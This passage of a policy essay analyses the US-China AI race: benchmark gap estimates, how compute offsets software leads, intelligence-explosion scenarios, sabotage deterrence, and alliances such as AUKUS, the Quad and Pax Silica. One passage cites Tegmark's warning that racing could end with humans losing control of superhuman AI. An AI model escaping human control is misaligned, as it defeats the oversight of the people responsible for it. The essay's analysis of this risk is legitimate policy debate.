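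The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), estimates the ability of AI models with a method from school testing, treating models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)), and CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and found it about as good as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

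DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only two months. Its estimate differs from CAISI's because the two used different tests. On one mathematics contest, DeepSeek's model and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and DeepSeek's model 44 percent. CAISI's figure is more trustworthy because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and developers cannot train their models on private questions.

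The gap has probably narrowed since then, but not equally for every skill. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The model was much weaker at hacking, which matters more for dominance. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in part of the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

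The cyber gap is shrinking too. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two Chinese models four to seven months behind the frontier. It put leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, six to ten months behind through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber gap at six to seven months.

*Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the shortest recent estimate of the overall gap, 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the model scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index when it came out in October. By early December the model was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the same index, probably because American companies had released newer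 ones. All these comparisons leave out unreleased models, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

### A lead in models, in use or in research speed

China could overtake the United States by building the best model. The coalition would then need to build or copy one as good, and its larger stock of chips would help it do so.

China could also lead in the use of AI, even with models no better than American ones, if its factories and armed forces adopted them faster. It already installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). But Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. Low Chinese prices explain some of that difference, but the revenue figures don't suggest that China is ahead in use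 overall. The coalition could not remove a lead in use by copying a model, because its companies and armies would still have to reorganize around it.

The most dangerous lead would be in AI that does AI research. A country whose AI improved itself faster than anyone else's would pull further ahead every month, and a rival that kept progressing at its old speed would never catch up.

### How much software progress extra compute can replace

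AI developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, through better algorithms and better data. If this software efficiency improves g-fold each year, a country that is L years ahead in software gets g^L times as much from each chip. A rival with R times as many chips draws level when R = g^L, so its compute cancels a software lead of

L = ln R / ln g years.

For example, suppose software efficiency triples every year and China is two years ahead. One Chinese chip then does the work of nine elsewhere. The United States has 72 percent of the world's AI compute and China has 10 percent, a ratio of 7.2 (R = 7.2), which is slightly too little to make up for the two years. American compute could offset a lead of at most about 1.8 years.

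The formula is a simplified illustration, not an estimate from the research literature. The table applies it to three compute ratios and four rates of software progress.

| Software lead that extra compute cancels, in months | R | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All US compute against all Chinese compute | 7.2 | 34 | 22 | 10 | 6 |
| The coalition without the United States | At most 1.8 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
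| Largest American developer against all Chinese compute | 1.4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The last row assumes that Beijing put all of China's chips into a single project and that the largest American developer had a fifth of the US total, or about 14 percent of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so the assumed share is near the top of that range. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and China, including smuggled chips, had nearly 2 million. By that count, a project with all of China's chips would already have had slightly more compute than OpenAI, and R would be below 1.

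In practice, China could not pool all its compute, since its companies need chips to serve their customers. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, assumed in one scenario that China would pool two-thirds of it. R would then be about 2.2, and at g = 3 the largest American developer could offset a Chinese lead of about eight months. Washington could also respond by pooling American compute, though it would have to get rival companies to work together.

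#### How fast software improves

Estimates of g range from about 2 to 60. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, based on a 2024 study. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates 3 from the cost of running models that reach a given benchmark score. That cost falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and the study removes the part of the fall due to cheaper hardware and price competition. This estimate is for running models, and the cost of training them may fall at a different rate.

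*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models that took different tests on a common scale, and its main estimate is 6× per year. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the least compute used to reach each level of capability falls. The 60× figure depends on the weight chosen for each level.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these and other estimates and gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true value is between 2 and 50. The range is wide because developers rarely publish how much compute they used, and a few odd cases can distort the result. GPT-5, for instance, came out a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, it would be a 240-million-fold improvement. Many estimates also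 assume that all developers have equally good software at any given time, and for one estimate, correcting this could make progress up to nine times slower.

If g is between 3 and 10, all American compute together could offset a Chinese software lead of 10 to 22 months, while a coalition of partners without the United States could offset a lead of 3 to 6 months.

#### Testing the formula on today's gap

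The present gap is a rough test of the formula. If American and Chinese software were equally good, the American advantage in compute should put American models 22 months ahead at g = 3 and 10 months ahead at g = 10. The measured gap is three to eight months, so the advantage has produced a smaller lead than the formula predicts.

One reason is that several American companies divide the compute among themselves. Another is that followers can learn from the leader. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute stay close behind them. These developers can copy published or leaked methods and train their models on answers from better ones, which is called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities with 3 percent of the compute. Gains across a broad range of skills are smaller. Epoch's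 author guesses that distillation reduces a tenfold compute disadvantage severalfold but does not remove it.

If China took the lead, American developers would copy Chinese models, and they would have more chips to do it with. Distillation would require access to the Chinese model, and Beijing would have good reason to stop companies from releasing models that gave China a decisive advantage. Copying also takes time, even when the method is known. A small academic team needed seven months to come close to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and a large new training run can take three months. The coalition might therefore be unable to shorten a Chinese lead of under six months by much.

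Having more chips may help the coalition in a way the formula leaves out, because some methods work better the more compute a developer has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a very small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. A coalition with more compute than China would therefore gain more from copying such a method than China did from using it. But the paper extrapolates to about 100,000 times the compute used in its largest experiments, so the size of the effect in modern models is uncertain.

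### Will the coalition keep its lead in compute?

The AI Futures Project thinks that compute decides the contest and expects China to stay three to six months behind through 2028. China has more people and trains more scientists, but the group doubts that talent could make up for a shortage of chips. In its model, giving a developer 1,000 times as many researchers, each as good as the best alive, speeds up progress only 25-fold, because the researchers have to wait for compute to test their ideas. Having two to four times as much human talent would therefore make little difference. OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff, which also suggests that compute matters more.

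Epoch AI agrees for the next two or three years and is less sure about the longer run. It argues that the richest companies attract most of the talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices. Major advances such as reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, have also come from companies with a lot of compute.

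Both arguments weaken after 2030. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* gives China "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States in compute and AI by then, because China might have learned to make EUV lithography machines and American data centers might be short of electricity. The AI Futures Project accepts much of this, and expects China to make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if the United States enforces its export controls poorly, or in the late 2030s if it enforces them well.

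Huawei's plans give no reason to expect an earlier date. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as China made in 2028, its output that year would be only 11 percent of Nvidia's.

The size of the lead the coalition could offset also depends heavily on American policy. Rhodium Group's projected ratios of American to Chinese compute for 2030 range from 3 to 17. At g = 3, a ratio of 3 would cancel a software lead of one year, and a ratio of 17 would cancel a lead of two years and seven months. If China drew level in compute, the United States could not use chips to cancel any lead, and the coalition would have to rely on copying, economic weight and armed force.

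### How long economic and military weight would last

A Chinese lead in the use of AI would first appear as faster growth. The broad coalition's output at PPP is 2.5 times China's if India is included and 2.1 times if it is not, so 2.3 is a fair middle figure. If China's continuously compounded growth rate were d higher than the coalition's, China would catch up in (ln 2.3)/d years. That is about 8 years if China grew 10 percentage points faster and under 3 years if it grew 30 points faster.

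A 10-point difference in growth rates has a precedent. In 2007 the Chinese economy grew about 12 points faster than the American one, though China was then much poorer and could grow by adopting existing technology. No large economy has sustained a 30-point advantage, which would require AI and robots to replace much human labor.

The coalition could adopt the same technology before the 8 years had passed. If it did so after two years and then matched China's growth, the ratio would fall from 2.3 to 1.9 in the 10-point case and to 1.3 in the 30-point case. The coalition would still be ahead in both cases, but in the 30-point case it would fall behind if it lost either India or the United States. The Pacific group, whose output barely exceeds China's, would fall behind within months in either case.

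Armies can also try to make up for worse technology with numbers. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out in 1916 how well this should work when every soldier can fire at any enemy. Let A and B be the numbers on each side, and a and b how many enemies one fighter on each side disables per day. Then

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA.

Under Lanchester's square law, two sides are evenly matched when aA² = bB², where A and B are the sizes of the armies and a and b are the effectiveness of each side's individual fighters. An army twice as large can hold its own against one whose fighters are four times as effective, because it has twice as many people shooting and each person it loses is half as large a share of its force.

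Under the square law, the coalition could offset a large Chinese advantage in quality. In a war over Taiwan that drew in only half of American forces, the coalition's share of military spending would be 1.8 times China's, by SIPRI's figures. If spending is used as a proxy for numbers, the coalition could offset Chinese forces 3.2 times as effective as its own. With the higher estimate of Chinese spending by Fravel and colleagues, the ratio falls to 1.3, and the coalition could offset Chinese forces only 1.7 times as effective.

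Real battles fit the law poorly. J. H. Engel's *A Verification of Lanchester's Law* (1954) found that it closely matched American losses on Iwo Jima, but that was a single battle on a small island. Daniel Willard's *Lanchester as a Force in History* (1962) examined some 1,500 land battles from 1618 to 1905 and found little sign of it. Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes's *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (2004) used daily figures for two of the largest battles of the Second World War and found that none of Lanchester's laws fit well and none was consistently better than the others.

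Lanchester had a second law for fighters who duel one at a time or shoot blindly into an area, under which doubling numbers offsets only a doubling of quality. By this law, the coalition's 1.8-to-1 advantage near Taiwan would offset Chinese forces 1.8 times as effective, which is a safer figure to plan with. AI could make even that figure too optimistic. If it let China build more drones as well as better ones, the coalition might lose its advantage in numbers. A successful cyberattack could also disable many weapons at once, however many the coalition had.

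### Could a lead speed itself up?

All these calculations assume that the leader improves at an ordinary pace. If AI took over AI research, the leader might improve much faster. Economists and AI researchers model this possibility using a number r, the returns to research. Each doubling of the total research done so far multiplies software efficiency by 2^r.

Suppose r is 2 and AI does all the research. Doubling the total research quadruples efficiency, so the same chips can do four times as much research per day. The next doubling of total research takes half as long, and progress accelerates until something stops it. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, and progress slows down. The threshold is r = 1, and published estimates fall on both sides of it.

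Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson have argued that self-accelerating progress is plausible. According to Epoch AI, they point out that the usual estimates of r assume software efficiency only triples each year. If it improves tenfold instead, the same research has produced more progress, so r must be higher. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden gave a 60 percent chance that automated research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period.

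On those numbers, a country that automated its research a year before its rivals could gain a three-year lead, and American compute would offset only 1.8 years of that at g = 3. With the 25-fold acceleration in the AI Futures Project's model, the leader would make 1.8 years of progress in less than four weeks. It might then use its AI to design better chips, break into rivals' networks or protect its own, and so make the lead permanent.

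The main objection is that research needs compute as well as researchers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that most of the efficiency gains it measured came from two changes whose benefits grew with the size of the training run. A University of Chicago group similarly found, in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, that the biggest past advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and test. If that remains true, a country with a tenth of the world's compute could not speed up its AI progress very much by itself. The objection is weaker if most progress comes from better training data, as some researchers believe.

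Phil Trammell raises a different difficulty in a report that Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarizes. Millions of AI researchers would have to divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. Some steps have to wait for others, so each additional researcher might contribute less.

Epoch's review considers an intelligence explosion less likely than its author previously thought, but does not rule it out. It gives about a 15 percent chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year of automation. A sevenfold compute advantage would not offset a gain that large.

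Even very fast progress would not necessarily give China a permanent lead. The coalition would probably be advancing too, and if it automated its own research two months after China, it could run several times as many AI researchers. Methods also spread. The AI Futures Project notes that companies poach one another's staff and learn a lot from using rival products, and stealing the finished model would erase the whole software lead at once. Finally, software efficiency must have some limit. As the leader approached it, the follower would catch up, and the side with more chips would then have the advantage again. The lead would become permanent only if China had used it to disarm or dominate its rivals before then.

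The coalition's compute is therefore most valuable before either side has automated AI research. If the coalition were two months behind at that point, it might recover, but a year might be too much to make up.

### Deterring a bid for dominance by threatening sabotage

A coalition that could not catch up with China might still stop it from building AI powerful enough to dominate other states. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang propose that states deter such projects by threatening to sabotage them. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

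Rivals would start with spying and covert interference, such as secretly corrupting a training run. If that failed, they could launch cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply, and finally they could bomb the data centers. The three think relations between the major powers already work this way, since large data centers are easy to find and hard to defend. They recommend building data centers far from cities and making clear in advance what would provoke an attack.

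Sabotage would suit the coalition because one capable member could do it alone, without a better model or the other members' agreement. An attack on a power station works the same day, while withholding chips or machines slows a rival over years. China's dependence on a limited number of large sites would help the attacker. Epoch AI can follow Horinger by satellite, so a foreign military presumably can too.

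The threat would be less convincing if China spread its work over dozens of smaller sites, and satellites cannot detect software breakthroughs. A government would have to recognize the dangerous project in time and then decide to risk a war over it. If automated research could produce a decisive lead in a few weeks, most governments would still be arguing about the evidence by then. They might also mistake an ordinary data center for the dangerous project and bomb it.

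China could retaliate in kind, and the United States has far more compute to lose. Japan and South Korea, which are within range of Chinese missiles, would be exposed even if Washington had ordered the attack without asking them. The threat is most believable while a Chinese lead is growing over many months and the coalition's own AI is still good enough to get past Chinese cyberdefenses. If the coalition waited until it was far behind, its only remaining option would be to physically attack a nuclear power.

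## What AUKUS, the Quad and Pax Silica pool

Shared weapons, factories and data centers take years to build, so the coalition would have to start pooling its resources before China took the lead. Three existing arrangements come closest to such pooling. AUKUS is a partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States on submarines and other military technology. The Quad is a forum of the United States, Japan, Australia and India. Pax Silica, which Washington launched in December 2025, is a much larger group focused on the supply chains behind AI. Part of AUKUS rests on a binding treaty, while the Quad and Pax Silica rest on political promises. None of the three arrangements involves sharing computing power.

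### AUKUS and its submarines

Pillar 1 of AUKUS is a plan to give Australia nuclear-powered attack submarines. These can stay underwater for months, so Australia could operate them near Taiwan, thousands of miles from their home port. Before AUKUS, the United States had shared this propulsion technology only with Britain. Security & Defence PLUS's *The Challenges to Making AUKUS Work* (2022) counts an agreement to exchange information about the technology among the partnership's early successes. A treaty in force since January 2025 also covers equipment and nuclear fuel. It runs until 2075, though any of the three countries can leave with a year's notice.

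| Planned date | Step | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| From 2027 | Up to four American submarines and one British one operate from HMAS Stirling, a base in Western Australia | The Pentagon has named the first, USS Colorado |
| Early 2030s | The United States sells Australia three Virginia-class submarines, and perhaps two more | Australia is paying to expand American shipyards |
| Late 2030s | Britain gets the first submarine of a new class, SSN-AUKUS | A design review ended in July 2026, and production starts in 2027 |
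| Early 2040s | Australia completes its first SSN-AUKUS | About 100 Australians were in nuclear training abroad in 2025 |

Submarine Rotational Force-West is a rotation of visiting submarines (United States Studies Centre, Sydney). The Pentagon has chosen the Colorado as the first US submarine to join it (Ceder 2026, *Pentagon announces first US submarine joining Submarine Rotational Force-West*). The design review for the new SSN-AUKUS class finished three months ahead of schedule (Langford 2026, *New nuclear sub design review finished ahead of schedule*), and the UK has confirmed that production will start in 2027 (Thomas 2026, *UK confirms SSN-AUKUS will start production in 2027*).

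The plan will cost Australia about $240 billion over more than 30 years, according to RNZ (2025). That is a little under $8 billion a year, or more than a fifth of Australia's total military spending in 2025. Australia has already paid some of the money to the United States, whose shipyards are to receive six payments of A$800 million.

These payments do not guarantee that Australia will get the submarines. Under a 2023 US law, the president must first certify that the sale would not weaken the US Navy's undersea forces. American yards have recently built about 1.2 Virginia-class submarines a year, roughly half the rate needed to supply both navies.

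The Pentagon reviewed AUKUS in 2025, at what CSIS's *The AUKUS Inflection* called a critical juncture, and the partnership survived. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, later called the review the "best thing" for AUKUS, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), but also described the submarines as American "crown jewels".

AUKUS does not oblige its members to fight for one another, and Australian ministers deny having promised to help defend Taiwan in return for the submarines. AUKUS will also add little to the coalition's forces this decade, because the submarines that rotate through Australia from 2027 already belong to the American and British navies. The rotation does move them closer to China.

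### AI, autonomy and quantum technology in AUKUS

Pillar 2 of AUKUS covers AI, autonomous vehicles, quantum technology, hypersonic missiles and electronic warfare. Its members have shared AI models, though only specialized ones. In a British trial in 2023, drones and ground vehicles from the three countries found and tracked military targets together. CSIS's *AUKUS Pillar Two* notes that the trial reportedly achieved several "world firsts". According to Britain's defense ministry, these included retraining AI models in flight and exchanging them between countries.

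Later trials tested how well the partners' equipment works together and withstands attack. Engineers in South Australia exposed robotic ground vehicles to jamming and other electronic attacks to see whether they could keep working. During a 2025 exercise, operators in Australia controlled an uncrewed British submarine more than 10,000 miles away. The three countries also developed software to analyze recordings from sonobuoys, the floating microphones that patrol aircraft drop to find submarines. They agreed in 2022 to test quantum technology for navigating without satellites, but have published few results.

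Trials like these do not by themselves give armed forces anything to use. *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), Bryce Barros's brief for the Australian think tank ASPI, argues that the partners should start from a shared military problem and measure how long they take to put a solution into service. Barros worries that they will otherwise keep running experiments without consistently fielding new weapons. National Security Journal similarly finds concrete results "hard to see". Edel is more positive in *AUKUS Turns Five* (2026). He thinks the partnership has built the "scaffolding" for deterrence but must still prove that the scaffolding can bear weight.

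American export rules caused some of the delay. Until 2024, British and Australian companies usually needed a State Department license to receive American military technology, and further permission to pass it on. Since September 2024, approved companies and agencies in the three countries have been able to exchange most of it without a license. The United States still requires licenses for a list of sensitive technologies, and changing the rules does not remove the habit of secrecy that National Security Journal describes.

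The exemption also makes it harder to enlarge the group. Japan and South Korea have begun formal consultations about joining Pillar 2 projects, according to University of Navarra's *Almost five years into AUKUS*. The exemption does not cover them, so a project that included either country could need licenses that the original three no longer need. This difficulty comes from relying on trust, since each new member is another place from which secrets could leak.

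### The Quad's technology and minerals projects

The Quad has no treaty, permanent staff or common budget. Its leaders held summits every year from 2021 to 2024, the last of them in Delaware in September 2024. India was due to host the next one in 2025, but no summit took place that year after Trump's tariffs damaged relations between Washington and New Delhi. The four foreign ministers met twice in 2025.

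Since 2021 the Quad's working group on critical and emerging technology has produced statements of principles and some small projects. By the 2024 summit, the members had committed about $20 million to a mobile network in Palau, a Pacific island state, designed to combine equipment from different makers. They had also agreed to share information about disruptions to chip supplies.

The Quad's main joint AI program, AI-ENGAGE, funds farming research and adds practically nothing to the coalition's compute. It began with about $7.5 million. At the server prices in the Supermicro smuggling case, that would buy roughly 400 H100-equivalents, or half a percent of the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site.

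In July 2025 the Quad's foreign ministers launched a Critical Minerals Initiative to find suppliers outside China and recover minerals from electronic waste. The initiative addresses one of the coalition's weaknesses, its dependence on Chinese refineries, but the ministers announced no joint fund for it. New mines and refineries also usually take many years to open.

India is the main reason the Quad has not become a defense pact. Indian governments want to choose sides in each dispute, and India still relies on Russian weapons. India also shares a disputed border of more than 2,000 miles with China, so China could punish it by land more easily than any other member. A mutual defense treaty could draw India into a war over Taiwan, while the other members could send few troops to the Himalayas in return.

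India can get much of what it wants without such a treaty. After Indian and Chinese soldiers fought in 2020, the United States gave India intelligence and cold-weather equipment. The four navies also train together in the annual Malabar exercise, which India keeps formally separate from the Quad. This cooperation helps the coalition prepare to work with India but leaves India free to stay out of a war.

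### Pax Silica

Seven countries signed the founding declaration of Pax Silica on December 12, 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*. India signed in February and Germany in June. The European Commission signed for the EU, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The Netherlands, home of the lithography company ASML, took part in the launch without signing, though The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists it as a member.

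Pax Silica's membership differs from that of the broad coalition. France and Canada have not signed individually, while the signatories include Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and several Latin American countries. Two signatories, Singapore and Kazakhstan, also belong to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, Pax Silica's Chinese-led counterpart. Signing the declaration therefore does not mean a country would side with the United States against China.

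Taiwan attended the Pax Silica launch only as a guest and has not signed, probably because most of the signatories do not recognize it as a state. Its companies can supply the members without belonging to the group, but Taiwan has no formal vote in a group whose plans depend on its factories.

The Pax Silica declaration is short and cautious. Its signatories "encourage efforts" to cooperate on AI models, compute, chips, minerals and energy, according to the full text in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. They recognize the importance of coordinating how they protect sensitive technology, but do not commit to adopting the same export controls. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls the declaration non-binding and argues that it repackages existing policies. Since that analysis, the group has grown and acquired some projects.

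The largest project is an industrial zone of 16 square kilometers at New Clark City in the Philippines, which would make chips and other electronics and house AI data centers. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* cites forecasts of 200,000 jobs and $70 billion of investment over ten years. The project has also drawn large protests. Opponents fear that it will displace Indigenous people and strain local power and water supplies, since it could use up to 90 million liters of water a day (Maxwell 2026, *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*).

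The American government has offered much smaller sums. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, and hoped that private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add more. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records that any of this money had been approved or spent. Even the full $250 million would be less than half a percent of the investment forecast for the Philippine zone.

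The State Department also offered up to $50 million for a system to verify and speed up shipments of technology through Panama. Applications closed in August, but by mid-November Bureaucracy Times had found no confirmed recipient. The system could make smuggling harder if customs officers in several countries used it, because they could compare what a shipper declared at each port.

Ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on November 15, 2026: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that the declaration defines the technologies and infrastructure they want to protect, including manufacturing knowledge, ports and energy networks. The declaration also proposes five working groups, one of them on security.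 Common definitions could help the signatories close the gaps between their export controls, but each government would still have to change its own rules.

### Comparison with NATO's Article 5

| | AUKUS | Quad | Pax Silica | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 3 | 4 | 25 signatories in August 2026 | 32 |
| Legal force | Binding treaty on nuclear propulsion | None | Non-binding declarations | Binding treaty |
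| What members share | Submarine technology, military experiments | Research, supply-chain information | Plans for supply chains and investment | Defense plans, command and some equipment |
| Delivered | Training, shipyard payments, trials | Small grants and projects | Working groups and a planned industrial zone | Standing headquarters and multinational forces |
| Duty if a member is attacked | None | None | None | Each member must assist |

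Even NATO members have considerable choice in how they respond to an attack on an ally. Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty commits each country to take "such action as it deems necessary", which could mean sending troops or only supplies. The promise is credible largely because the members have spent decades preparing to keep it, with a joint command, common plans and soldiers from many countries stationed near Russia.

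An equivalent promise about AI would be harder to write. Governments can usually recognize an armed attack, but they might not agree that China had taken a dangerous lead. DeepSeek's and CAISI's estimates of how far V4 Pro trailed the best American models differed by six months. A treaty that took effect when China gained a six-month lead would be of little use if its members could not agree on how to measure that lead. A treaty might work better if it required specific steps in advance, such as keeping a reserve of chips for partners or applying the same export controls.

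### Whether partners can count on compute and models

AUKUS comes closest to pooling AI, because its members have exchanged models during trials. But a model that recognizes vehicles in drone footage is very different from a leading general-purpose model. AUKUS also gives Britain and Australia no right to American companies' models or the chips to run them. The Quad pays for a little research. Pax Silica may eventually lead to more data centers, but companies would own them and decide who could use them.

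The signatories of Pax Silica's founding declaration say they will "endeavor to provide access" to AI technology for trusted partners. This helps explain why India joined, according to Bhandari (2026) in *India Signs the Pax Silica*. India's AI developers depend on Nvidia and Google chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration put India among the countries that would need licenses for advanced chips, though the Trump administration later withdrew the rule. Bhandari argues that Washington must assure India that it will not arbitrarily withdraw technology, but expects India to keep hedging either way.

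In June 2026, the month Germany and the EU signed Pax Silica, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The National reports that the order covered even foreigners living in the United States. Commerce had warned that the models might fall into the wrong hands. A State Department representative said that protecting critical technology was compatible with the purpose of Pax Silica. Washington can impose or lift such an order quickly, so partners cannot rely on American models in an emergency unless they have a firmer guarantee.

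The United States has given an ally firmer access to a sensitive technology before. Britain draws the Trident missiles for its nuclear submarines from a stock it shares with the US Navy, under a 1963 sales agreement that the two governments later extended. Britain makes its own warheads and controls their use. A similar agreement could let a partner run American AI models in its own secure data centers. It would be easier to offer to a close ally than to a group of 25 countries, because each additional site would give Chinese spies another chance to steal the models.

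### Amodei's entente and proposals for a shared project

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure the AI supply chain, develop powerful AI quickly and keep chips and chip-making machines from their adversaries. The entente would use its lead to gain military superiority. It would also offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it, as the United States offered civilian nuclear technology under its Atoms for Peace program in the 1950s. Amodei hoped that even its rivals would eventually find it better to accept the offer than to keep competing.

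The physicist Max Tegmark objects that nobody knows how to control AI much more capable than humans, so a race to build it could end with both sides losing control, whichever was ahead. He wants governments to set safety standards that would allow useful AI but stop developers from building systems they could not control. That would require China to accept similar limits, which it might be less willing to do if it were ahead.

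A Chinese lead would also undermine the entente, because Amodei's plan assumes that the democracies have the best AI to offer. If China had it, undecided countries might prefer China's offer. The democracies would still have more chips and could keep withholding chip-making machines, but they would be trying to gain time to catch up instead of using a lead to win support.

Other proposals would create a joint laboratory, often called a "CERN for AI". CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, began in 1954 with 12 member states, and its members contribute according to the size of their economies. The model suits research that no member could afford alone. However, CERN publishes its results, while a laboratory trying to overtake China would have to keep its best methods secret. It would also have to work as fast as private companies, though its funding and rules would depend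 on many governments.

Compute is a larger obstacle if the United States stays out. The other partners' share of the world's AI compute may be as low as 10 percent, so all the AI chips on their territory combined could provide less compute than the largest American developer has. The partners also could not use all of those chips for one project, because companies need many of them to serve customers and American firms own some of them.

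Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought suggested in 2025 that an American-led AI project could copy Intelsat, which the United States and its partners founded in 1964 and which built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. The United States supplied most of the technology and at first held 61 percent of the shares, while other countries invested smaller amounts and got a say in decisions. In an AI version, partners could contribute money, electricity, memory chips or lithography machines in return for votes and access to the models. The partners would then pool their resources in one leading model instead of splitting them among separate national projects.

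The strongest objection is that the United States has little reason to accept this while it is ahead. It already has most of the coalition's AI compute, and sharing control would slow its decisions and expose its secrets. The US government would also have to persuade competing companies to merge their work or lend their chips. The partners could bargain with the inputs only they make, but withholding those inputs would weaken the American developers on whom the coalition relies.

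If China moved ahead, Washington would have more reason to share but little time to negotiate. Intelsat began under a temporary agreement, and its permanent one did not take effect until 1973. Even pooling all American compute would probably offset only a Chinese software lead of less than two years. The partners would therefore need to settle at least the temporary terms in advance, including who would provide the chips, who could use the models and whether Washington could cut off a member.

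## Whether the members would hold together under Chinese pressure

Even if the partners agreed on such terms in advance, China could try to make them back out. It could threaten some members, reward others and let the rest decide that the dispute did not concern them. Political scientists disagree about how states respond when one country becomes much stronger than its neighbors, and their theories imply different responses to a Chinese lead in AI.

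### Balancing, buck-passing and joining the stronger side

Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states balance against threats, not simply against power. He considered a country more threatening if it has large resources, is close by, can attack effectively and seems to have aggressive intentions. Walt studied 36 alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and found that states joined forces against a threatening country far more often than they sided with it.

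An AI lead would increase China's resources and its ability to attack, but Japan, Taiwan and India would feel more threatened than most of Europe because they are closer to China. China's behavior would also matter. Walt's theory predicts a weak response if China used its lead mainly to sell cheap AI services, and a strong one if it shut down Taiwan's power grid. However, Walt thought weak states that border a strong one and have no capable ally might give in instead of resisting.

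John Mearsheimer also expects states to resist a rising power, but in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) he argues that they first try to leave the task to another state, which he calls buck-passing. In the 1930s Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped that another country would contain Germany. Mearsheimer thinks buck-passing becomes less likely when the rising power is too strong for any one state to contain. If China had a small AI lead, most partners would therefore leave the catching up to the United States. They would make sacrifices only when Washington was plainly failing, and by then a fast-growing lead might be too large to offset.

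Some states might join China. Political scientists call siding with the stronger power bandwagoning, and Walt treated it mostly as surrender. Randall Schweller replied in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) that states often do it willingly, for gain. Italy, for example, entered the Second World War on Germany's side in June 1940, when France was nearly beaten and Italy hoped to gain territory. If China had the best AI, it could offer its models cheaply to governments that stopped enforcing chip controls. Such an offer might split the coalition more quietly than a threat, because a government could accept it without admitting that it had changed sides.

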